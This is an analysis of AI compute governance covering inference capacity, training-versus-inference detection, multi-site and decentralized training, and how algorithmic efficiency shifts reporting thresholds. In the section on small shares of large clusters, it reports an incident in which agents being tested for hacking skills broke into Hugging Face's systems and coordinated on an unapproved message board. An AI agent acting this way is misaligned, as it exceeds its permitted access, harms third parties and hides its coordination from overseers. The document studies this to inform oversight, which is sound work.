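A cluster at the 2023 order's threshold runs at 10^20 FLOP/s, which takes about 101,000 H100s in dense 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose all of them run one model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. (The model may have many more in total, because large models often use only some of their parameters at a time.) The number of copies follows in three steps:

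1. At 10% utilization, the cluster performs 10^19 useful operations per second.
2. Each token takes 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10^11 operations, so the cluster generates 5 × 10^7 tokens per second.
3. If each copy writes 50 tokens per second, the cluster runs a million copies at once.

A "copy" here is one stream of text, and many streams share the same chips. The calculation leaves out the computation for reading users' requests and the extra arithmetic for long conversations.

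Utilization is the hardest assumption to estimate. For reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference, Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in an appendix. The table varies utilization, then the amount of inference per task, with everything else fixed.

| Change to the example | Copies at once | H100s per copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Utilization of 1% | 100,000 | 1 |
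| Utilization of 20% | 2,000,000 | 0.05 |
| 100 times as much inference per task | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 times as much inference per task | 100 | 1,000 |

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but it can still distinguish a company that can run a million copies from one that can run a thousand. Comparisons between owners are more reliable than the estimate for any single owner, because an error in the assumptions affects every owner's estimate. By Epoch AI's estimates, SpaceXAI had about 35% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, so it could have run about 35% as many copies of a similar model.

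Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides an independent check. It estimates that a rack of 72 GB200s running Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, generates about 400,000 tokens per second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit would have about 556 such racks and generate 220 million tokens per second, over four times as many as in the example. Much of the gap arises because Kimi K2.6 uses fewer than half as many parameters per token and the racks do most of its arithmetic in the faster 4-bit format.

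The bottom two rows of the table show how inference scaling can favor hardware reports. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given level, its developer can run only a hundredth as many copies on the day it is ready. A company that relies on heavy inference for its best results therefore needs a lot of hardware to use them widely. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference may only be feasible on large clusters that a government would already be monitoring.

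That reassurance doesn't apply to someone who needs only a few tasks done. Ord's example is someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, who needs one very good answer rather than a million ordinary ones. At 10,000 times the usual inference compute, one copy of the model would occupy about 1,000 H100s and draw 1.6 MW. The site would be large enough for the EIA's proposed survey but too small for California's law or the bills in Congress. If the user could wait ten times as long, 100 chips might be enough.

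### Where FLOP/s misjudges inference

A model first processes the whole input at once, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Epoch AI calculates that for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of GB200s, fetching the parameters for 1,000 tokens of output takes about 0.87 seconds, while the arithmetic for one user takes less than a millisecond.

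Operators avoid most of this waste by using each fetch to serve hundreds of users at once. But the chips also keep a record of each conversation in memory, which grows with the conversation and has to be read for every new token. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, explains that long agent conversations can fill the fastest memory, so operators have to move some of the records to slower memory or disks. The speed of those transfers then matters too, which a FLOP/s rating doesn't include.

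Input length alone can greatly change a cluster's output. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200s and GB300s in the world at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. Output falls by a factor of 40 while the rated speed stays the same, because longer inputs take more arithmetic and memory. If the output of the 556 racks fell by the same factor, they would run 110,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 instead of 4.4 million.

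The rating is even less reliable for chips with large, fast memory but slow arithmetic. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls on faster chips. Its dense 16-bit speed is about 15% of the H100's, but it has more memory (96 GB against 80) and reads it faster (4 terabytes per second against 3.35). A cluster of 101,000 H20s has a rating of 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, far below the 2023 order's threshold. When memory is the bottleneck, this cluster can generate text at least as fast as one with the same number of H100s, which its owner would have had to report.

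The error also affects estimates of growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. An official who tracked only FLOP/s would have underestimated the growth in agent capacity by a factor of about 1.8. Epoch AI's H100 equivalents have the same weakness, because they compare chips by peak dense 8-bit speed (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

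The chip model and count, which the energy reports lack, would help here too. An official could use them to look up how much memory the chips have and how fast it is, then calculate separate figures for training and inference. Memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a report without it omits much of what the owner paid for.

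A test of real performance would give a better estimate of how many coding agents a site can run than FLOP/s does. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays the work of coding agents on a system and measures how many the system can support per megawatt. Multiplying that figure by a site's power would give an estimate for the whole site. But the result depends on the model, the software and the speed users expect, so a regulator would have to keep updating the test, and figures from different years would be hard to compare.

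### A small share of a large cluster

An official can't tell what the copies are doing from even an accurate estimate of their number. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the case at OpenAI's offices for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the findings, puts the number of agents at about 1,200.

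On the example's assumptions, 1,200 agents are 0.12% of the cluster's million copies. They need about 120 H100s, or 15 standard servers, and draw less than 200 kW. OpenAI's agents may well have used more computation, but at ten times as much per agent they would still use only 1.2% of the cluster. An official with a perfect register would have seen no change in July. The monthly energy figures that California will collect would not have revealed the agents either, because a load that small is within the ordinary variation in energy use.

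Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. A duty to report every group of 120 H100s would require many universities and ordinary businesses to report, but their reports would still not show what their agents were doing. A regulator depends on the developer's records and on a duty to report incidents for that information.

### Telling training from inference

If a law restricted training but allowed inference, officials would need to be able to tell which one a cluster was running. Reuel and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2025. Researchers have since made progress, most clearly for operators who aren't trying to hide what they run.

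Ansari's April 2026 review of hardware monitoring cites 95% accuracy in recognizing AI training across ten model designs, using signals such as power, network traffic and processor activity. That result assumes a cooperative cloud company. Power consumption alone is less reliable, because a climate simulation or a financial model can also keep a data center's power use high for days. Ansari found no published study that measured how often a power-based method would raise a false alarm.

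Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to the power supply of a single H200 and took ten million readings per second. From 930 five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, which changes the model's parameters at the end of a training step and does not occur in ordinary inference.

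An accuracy of 97% is still too low for a monitor that reacts to every reading. A day has 17,280 five-second periods. If the software misread 3% of them on a chip that did only inference, it would raise about 520 false alarms a day for that chip. An inspector could wait for a pattern over several hours, which would help if the errors were scattered but not if some unusual inference program looked like training every time.

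Operators might also disguise their training. Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training programs altered to look like inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) draws on 93 training programs, 59 of them disguised, and uses readings that don't slow the chips down. WAVE, which relies on more detailed counters, identifies inference with 87 to 93% accuracy but makes a program take 13 to 54 times as long.

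Monitoring whole racks would be less intrusive than putting a probe on each chip. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites research in cloud data centers which found that training comes within about 3% of the equipment's maximum power, because the chips work in step and peak together. Inference leaves about 21% unused, because requests arrive at different times. This difference could help an inspector choose which racks to examine, though other jobs that run thousands of chips in step might look like training.

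Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful. Suppose a cluster spends ten minutes generating attempts and then 30 seconds updating the model. About 95% of its five-second periods contain no update and look like inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) counts a five-second period as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step, so it would class most of this work as inference.

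The law may count the same work as training. Ord notes that inference during training counts toward the EU's threshold, and California's SB 53 includes reinforcement learning in its total. According to a report Ord cites, xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4, or about 10^26 FLOP. A regulator could wrongly conclude that a developer wasn't training a model because a sensor had correctly identified most of that work as inference.

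A more promising approach is to have the operator declare what it is running and then check for departures from the declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* includes a detector that does this by learning the electrical pattern of the declared work, without using examples of training. This avoids having to define training by its power readings, but it requires a detailed declaration and a sensor, and the reporting duties in the 2023 order and the energy laws included neither.

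### Which questions become easier, and which harder

Hardware reports are becoming more useful for judging who could put an advanced model to wide use. When a model is cheap to run, a thief or rival who obtains a copy has most of what they need. Ord argues that stealing a model is less attractive if it performs well only with 100 times as much inference, because the thief still has to pay for the computation. For a model like that, officials who know how much hardware a group has can better judge what the group could do with it. They can also estimate how many copies of a new model a developer could run on the day it is finished.

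Hardware reports are becoming less useful for finding out who is training the next advanced model. A cluster of 100,000 H100s may spend all year running inference for customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a complete list of clusters would include a lot of hardware they don't use. Without the tenants' names, an official would struggle to pick out the clusters these developers use.

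Hardware reports are also a poor guide to how capable a developer's best model has become. Ord describes a process in which a developer uses extra inference to improve a model's answers, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the extra inference, and repeats both steps. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way, though Ord is unsure whether the method would work as well for language models. If it did, a company could make rapid progress on hardware it had reported years earlier without any change to the register.

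Inference also weakens a reporting threshold that applies to single clusters, because an owner can easily spread inference over several sites. An owner with 200,000 H100s, split evenly among 20 sites, could run two million copies on the example's assumptions and would have had nothing to report under the 2023 order. Ord expects data-center monitoring to become less effective for this reason. Legislators could close much of this gap by applying the threshold to an owner's total chips across all sites. This owner would then have to report 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

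## Whether training spread over many sites escapes cluster reporting

Training is harder to split across sites than inference because the chips have to keep combining their results. Developers have still found ways to do it, so a reporting threshold for single clusters can miss some training runs too.

How much spreading a training run over many sites matters for cluster reporting depends on who owns the sites. In multi-site training, one developer splits a run among several data centers it controls, which are usually large. In decentralized training, many small sites, often with different owners, join a run over the ordinary internet. Kryś and colleagues, who call multi-site training "distributed", note that policy discussions often confuse the two. Both use much the same algorithms, but an official would look for industrial buildings to find multi-site training and for individual servers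 to find decentralized training.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters at two data centers. In ordinary training, the two sites have to combine their proposed changes to every parameter after each step. At 2 bytes per parameter, each site must send about 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, that takes 160 seconds.

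If the arithmetic for one step takes 10 seconds and the exchange between sites takes 160, the chips are busy 6% of the time. The developer can raise that share by buying much faster links or by having the sites exchange less data. With one exchange every 100 steps, the chips compute for 1,000 seconds and wait for 160, so they are busy 86% of the time. If the sites also shorten each number from 16 bits to 4, the wait falls to 40 seconds and the chips are busy 96% of the time.

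### How sites can train alone for a while

Simply exchanging less often would let the copies of the model drift apart. The best-known way of managing this comes from Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind. The method works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, which can be several hundred.
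3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved from its starting value.
4. The sites average these movements and apply the average to the starting values. They also carry over part of the previous rounds' movement, which is called momentum.
5. All the sites continue from the result.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 at two sites and ends at 0.90 at one and 0.94 at the other. The drops of 0.10 and 0.06 average 0.08, so both sites restart from 0.92, before any adjustment for momentum. With eight groups of chips, Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training on a standard collection of web text while communicating 500 times less.

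The original method still sends all the parameters in one burst, and the chips wait for it to finish. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) send a few layers of the model at a time, keep training while the data is in transit, and use only four bits for each number sent. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model and 250 billion tokens of text, ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes between sites and the new method exchanged 11. Over a 1 Gbit/s link, the run would take 1,097 hours with ordinary training and less than nine with the new method. The two models predicted text equally well.

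The results for a 100-billion-parameter model come only from a simulation. In it, ordinary training needed about 300 Gbit/s between sites to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while the paper's method needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s.

Every site still had to keep pace with the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program that collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that breaks down can rejoin later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, chips split into eight independent groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, against 58% with ordinary training. The groups can also use different generations of chips.

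Google DeepMind (2026) reports using this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The company describes that speed as relatively achievable with existing internet connections between data centers.

### What it costs in quality

Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found no overall loss of quality for models of up to 9 billion parameters. After some further training, one of its 5-billion-parameter models scored 35.4 on a mathematics test and 18.6 on a knowledge test, compared with 23.8 and 21.4 for the ordinary model. Differences in both directions suggest noise more than a consistent penalty.

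Other groups have had less success. The same paper cites a team whose variant of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports two attempts to use one component of the streaming method, training while data is in transit, on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Both broke down within about 900 steps. The researchers had left out the piece-by-piece sending, which they now think keeps training stable. The failure therefore doesn't refute the full method, but it suggests that developers can't freely choose which parts of it to use.

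The penalty also grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites, which the article calls naive, would require six times as much compute for the same result. A company with four or eight large campuses would therefore lose little, while a network of thousands of volunteers could lose a lot. The loss may be smaller for large models, because Douillard and colleagues found that their method improved slightly faster with model size than ordinary training did.

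### Multi-site training by large companies

A company with enough money doesn't need these methods, because it can lay its own fiber. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Sevilla and Troynikov (2025) modeled a training run about 100 times larger than any known at the time. By "decentralized" they mean spread over many sites, all controlled by one company. The data centers would sit near 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and would be joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts (GW), hold about 3.7 million NVIDIA chips and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

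In this design the sites synchronize after every step, as in ordinary training, so splitting the run does not reduce the model's quality. The run has about 1.8 million steps, which leaves less than five seconds for each. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber. With links of 6 million Gbit/s between neighboring sites, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, even for a model with 72 trillion parameters. That is less than 5% of the time for a step, so the run would last at most five days longer than at a single site.

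The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Distance no longer seems to be a serious technical obstacle for the richest developers, though the estimate is calculated and nobody has built such a network at this scale.

Sevilla and Troynikov still expect companies to prefer a single campus when they can get the power, because more sites mean more permits, more links that can fail and more complicated software. They expect single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and several linked sites for clusters above 10 GW. The main reason to spread out is electricity. In the United States, requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months, and utilities would rather not depend on one very large customer.

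Developers already do this on a smaller scale:

- Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Sevilla and Troynikov.
- Kryś and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data center, at distances the companies have not disclosed.
- NVIDIA tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart in May 2025.
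- Microsoft plans a network of large data centers for training across regions. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who says the company has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion.

Reinforcement learning makes multi-site training even easier. One site can generate the model's attempts at tasks using slightly outdated parameters while another updates the model, so neither has to wait for an exchange at every step. As developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, they have less reason to keep all of it on one campus.

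#### What a register would show

Even the smallest of the 23 sites in the model would have about 110,000 chips and a speed of 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That is nearly three times the threshold in the 2023 executive order, so the owner would have had to report every site. An official could add up the 23 reports and get the right total, but would have to ask about the fiber connecting the sites to learn that they worked as one cluster.

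Because the order counted only machines "co-located in a single datacenter", a company did not have to report large sites that each fell below the threshold, even if their combined capacity exceeded it. At the 16-bit rating, a company with 240,000 H100s divided equally among three campuses would have had nothing to report, although the three together would be faster than Colossus was in March 2025.

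Such a company would still be visible, because each campus would draw about 125 MW and exceed every power threshold in the energy laws and bills. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database built from satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026 with only 86 sites. The single-site wording would therefore leave a government with a worse list than outsiders can compile.

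The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 draft rule did not require a cluster to be at a single site, but it did require the cluster's machines to be connected by links of more than 300 Gbit/s. Google DeepMind trained across four regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, so the clusters in those regions would count separately under the draft, regardless of their size.

### Decentralized training over the internet

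Home internet connections are much slower. Epoch AI calculates that ordinary training of a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. So decentralized projects depend entirely on training methods that require little communication.

Prime Intellect, a startup, used DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 14 servers with 112 H100s in total. The servers trained independently for 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes synchronizing. For INTELLECT-2, the company further trained a finished 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using more than 800 contributed machines, most of which generated attempts at tasks. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the result seemed worse than the original model, though they say the reinforcement learning may have been the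 cause, rather than the decentralization. INTELLECT-3 was larger, but Prime Intellect trained it in a centralized cluster, so it isn't evidence about decentralized training.

The clearest advance came from Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), who describe in *Covenant-72B* how they trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips could join without approval. A blockchain tracked the participants, and a validator program checked whether each participant's update improved the model's text prediction. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 17 per round.

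The participants trained alone for 20 minutes and then exchanged compressed updates in 70 seconds, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Their connections were no faster than 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. Lidin and colleagues compared the model with others on several tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 25%. The compute figures below use the same six-operation rule.

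| Model | Training | FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Decentralized | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Centralized | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7% |
| Consilience 40B | Decentralized | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Decentralized | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Centralized | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Centralized | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is the first decentralized model in the table to roughly match centralized ones of its size. It does worse than K2 and LLaMA-2-70B on some of the other tests, and the models differ in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of decentralization. The centralized models are also old. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, so a model that matches it in 2026 is still far behind the frontier.

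The largest published compute estimate for a frontier model is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B used roughly a thousandth of that, or about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Its training network was also slow. The batch size and average number of participants imply that the run took about 80 days, at a useful speed of 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take 46 years. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the network's speed at more than ten times this figure, but even at that speed, 10^26 FLOP would take three and a half years.

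None of the laws and proposals on data centers would have alerted an official to the run. A standard server with eight B200s draws roughly 14 kW, far below the lowest power threshold, the EU's 500 kW. If the server is in a commercial data center, the operator may have to file an energy report, but the report won't list one tenant's server.

### How fast decentralized runs could grow

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would gain on frontier runs by a factor of four each year and close a 1,000-fold gap in about five years (Epoch AI gives five and a half). Epoch AI doesn't predict this, because it doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips.

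Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to estimate how large decentralized training runs could get. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. In 100 days that would give 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as was used to train GPT-4, but only if the chips ran at full speed throughout and suited AI training, and many of them would not. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data center of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI infers that decentralized runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their current size, and that rapid growth could last three to six years.

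Those last two figures don't quite agree. At 20-fold a year, growth by a factor of 50 takes 16 months and growth by a factor of 5,000 takes less than three years, so the runs would either reach these limits sooner than the article suggests or grow more slowly. Recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, released about 15 months earlier. That is a little over fivefold a year, no faster than compute growth at the frontier, although two runs are weak evidence for a trend.

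Money is probably the tighter constraint. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the main startups in the field had raised a total of about $145 million, while the hardware in Colossus alone cost around $7 billion. They also point out that low-communication methods change how developers can use chips but don't reduce the number they need, and that the largest companies can adopt any improvement themselves. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* similarly concludes that multi-site training in Europe would help with power and political coordination but would not narrow its shortage of chips.

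Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training runs are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade, which seems right on present evidence. But it warns regulators that a rule that depends on training taking place in large data centers cannot reach models small enough for decentralized projects to train, and that the maximum size of those models is growing.

These projects publish their methods and often their models, so an official can learn about them by reading. A group that wanted to avoid notice would be harder to detect. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from modeling that thresholds based only on cluster speed leave a gap that developers could exploit by distributing their training.

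### Repairs to the single-site definition

#### Totals per owner

Counting an owner's chips across all sites is the best fix for multi-site training, and it would also close much of the gap for inference. The rule would need to treat companies under common control as one owner, and a minimum size per site would spare them from listing every server. The rule would also cover some owners whose sites are never used together, but they would have little extra paperwork.

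The form could also ask which sites are connected by dedicated fiber and how fast the links are. The answers would help officials see which campuses could be used together for training. They should not determine whether the owner has to report, because the link speed needed for training across sites has already fallen from hundreds of gigabits per second to a few.

A total per owner doesn't help much when a developer rents from several cloud companies. Kryś and colleagues call splitting a run this way "compute structuring" and think it will be hard to detect unless cloud companies share information. Similarly, if European countries pooled their clusters for one run, each government might see only the part on its own territory.

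Adding up each owner's chips does almost nothing to detect decentralized training, because a participant with eight chips is far below any practical threshold. Barnett warns that lowering the limit for unmonitored clusters makes tracking both harder and more intrusive.

#### Memory thresholds

Barnett and Rahman both suggest counting a cluster's memory as well as its speed. In DiLoCo, each site holds a complete copy of the model and the extra numbers used to train it. At the 12 bytes per parameter that Douillard and colleagues use, a 100-billion-parameter model needs about 1,200 GB, not counting working space. A slow site can compensate by running longer, but it can't easily train a model that doesn't fit in its memory. A memory threshold would also cover clusters of chips like the H20, which have a low speed rating but a lot of memory.

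Because inference needs memory too, a memory threshold low enough to cover decentralized training would also cover many businesses and universities that only run finished models. The threshold would become less effective if developers split the model itself among participants, as the startup Pluralis Research has done with models of about 8 billion parameters.

#### Chip registries and whistleblowers

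A chip registry, which records who holds each chip from the factory onward, would cover small holdings without requiring anyone to define a cluster. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them. An official could use the registry to find one owner's chips at many sites. A decentralized run would be harder to find, because its participants might have nothing in common in the records except that each owns a few servers.

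Rahman also recommends whistleblowing as a countermeasure. A secret training run of any size needs engineers, buyers and accountants, and one of them may speak up if the law offers protection or a reward. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. A program aimed at hidden clusters would also have to protect the staff of data centers and chip resellers, who may know about the hardware without working for the developer.

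For open projects, the most practical step may be to require whoever organizes the run to report it. Covenant AI knew how much compute its network had used, even though it didn't own the machines. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training system was fully decentralized in 2025, so there was still an organizer to ask. Some projects aim to remove that role, which would leave officials with only the individual participants to ask.

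## How cheaper training and faster chips move the reporting line

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a training run needs, whereas spreading the run over many sites barely changes it. As algorithms improve, developers can eventually match an older model's capability on clusters too small to report. Meanwhile, chips get faster and companies buy more of them, so more clusters exceed any fixed threshold. A regulator who never changes the threshold will therefore receive more reports each year while missing more of the developers who could train a model of a given capability.

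### More clusters above the threshold

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines what happens as chips and algorithms give developers more for their money. If the computing speed a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, a 10^20 FLOP/s cluster that cost about $3.5 billion in early 2025 would cost $1.75 billion in 2027 and about $440 million in 2031, which many more companies could afford.

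The largest developers have also been spending more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and Epoch AI both put the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If the leading run were 10^26 FLOP today, it would be 125 times as large after three years at that rate. A cluster at the old threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s needs 29 days for today's run. The developer would need 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP/s to finish the larger run in the same time. The owner of a cluster at the old threshold would then have less than 1% of the leader's speed and would still have to report.

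Epoch AI expects tens to hundreds of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2030. It thinks the true number will probably be higher, because public records tend to miss models well behind the frontier. The number of clusters may not grow at the same rate, since one cluster can train several models.

### How fast training needs fall

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and others found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training.

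Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a factor of 6. They used 38 tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share a training method. They obtained an average k of 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the answer depends heavily on which family they use. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

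The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. For a dozen levels of capability, Scher measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute that had reached each level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was almost 60. Individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000, so a few unusual models can change the average a lot. After considering other research, Scher settled on 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

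The estimates differ partly because Scher includes later stages of training and "distilled" models, which are trained on a larger model's outputs. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out because a count of the small model's training compute omits the compute used to train the larger one. Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

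Scher argues that companies trying to catch up will learn from whatever models exist, so estimates of how fast they catch up should include distillation. That seems right for a regulator who wants to know how soon others could copy a capability. But distillation saves compute only after someone has trained the larger model, probably on a large cluster.

One critic replied that newer models are more closely tuned to popular tests, and that reasoning models reach high scores partly by using more compute when they answer. Still, the critic's forecast was not far from Scher's. For one capability level, Scher forecast that the compute needed would fall by a factor of 20 over the following year, and the critic forecast a factor of about 13.

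Small developers may benefit less than any of these figures suggest. The 2024 estimate implied that pre-training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested individual improvements on small models and surveyed earlier research on others. Together, these improvements explained a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

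The paper attributes most of the remaining gain to changes that help more as training compute grows, above all the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which most language models now use. In its experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the models were trained to a higher standard. However, those runs used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23.

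Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, now guesses in the Epoch AI article that the overall factor is about 10 a year, with an 80% chance it is between 2 and 50. He thinks better training data may explain much of it. A regulator could reasonably plan for a factor between 3 and 10, but shouldn't write any single rate into law.

### The same capability three years later

Suppose that training a model with some new capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 a year, it is 10^26 ÷ 27, or 3.7 × 10^24, after three years. The following table gives the cluster that would finish the run in the same 29 days, using H100s in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization:

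| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after three years | Cluster speed (FLOP/s) | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 101,000 | 158 MW |
| Factor of 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^18 | 3,700 | 5.8 MW |
| Factor of 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^17 | 470 | 730 kW |
| Factor of 16 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 25 | 39 kW |
| Factor of 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 4.6 × 10^14 | Half of one | Under 1 kW |

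The last row is hard to believe because Scher measured two years in which many companies were catching up quickly, and that rate probably can't continue for three more years at one level of capability. But even the slowest rate in the table brings the cluster needed for the run far below the 2023 order's threshold. After one year at a factor of 3, about 34,000 H100s would be enough, and their owner wouldn't have to report them under either the 16-bit or the 8-bit reading.

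The energy laws would cover the run's site for longer. At a factor of 3, the cluster falls below California's 10 MW threshold within three years but remains well above the 1 MW in the EIA's proposed survey. At a factor of 6, it falls below the EIA's threshold too, though it would still be large enough for the EU's database. Newer chips shrink the cluster further. About 185 GB300s match the 16-bit speed of the 470 H100s and fit in three racks.

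### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that efficiency helps large owners as well as small ones. In their model, the number of operations a developer gets for its money depends on hardware, and the performance it gets from those operations depends on algorithms. An improvement in either lets more developers afford a given level of performance, which they call the access effect, and gives each developer more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

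Suppose one company has enough compute for a training run of 10^26 FLOP and a smaller one has enough for 3.7 × 10^24. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of 3 a year, the smaller company can match the larger one's present model in three years. By then, the larger company can use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that would take 2.7 × 10^27 with today's methods. If it has also increased its compute fivefold each year, it can train a model that would take 3.4 × 10^29, and the smaller company is further behind than it was at the start.

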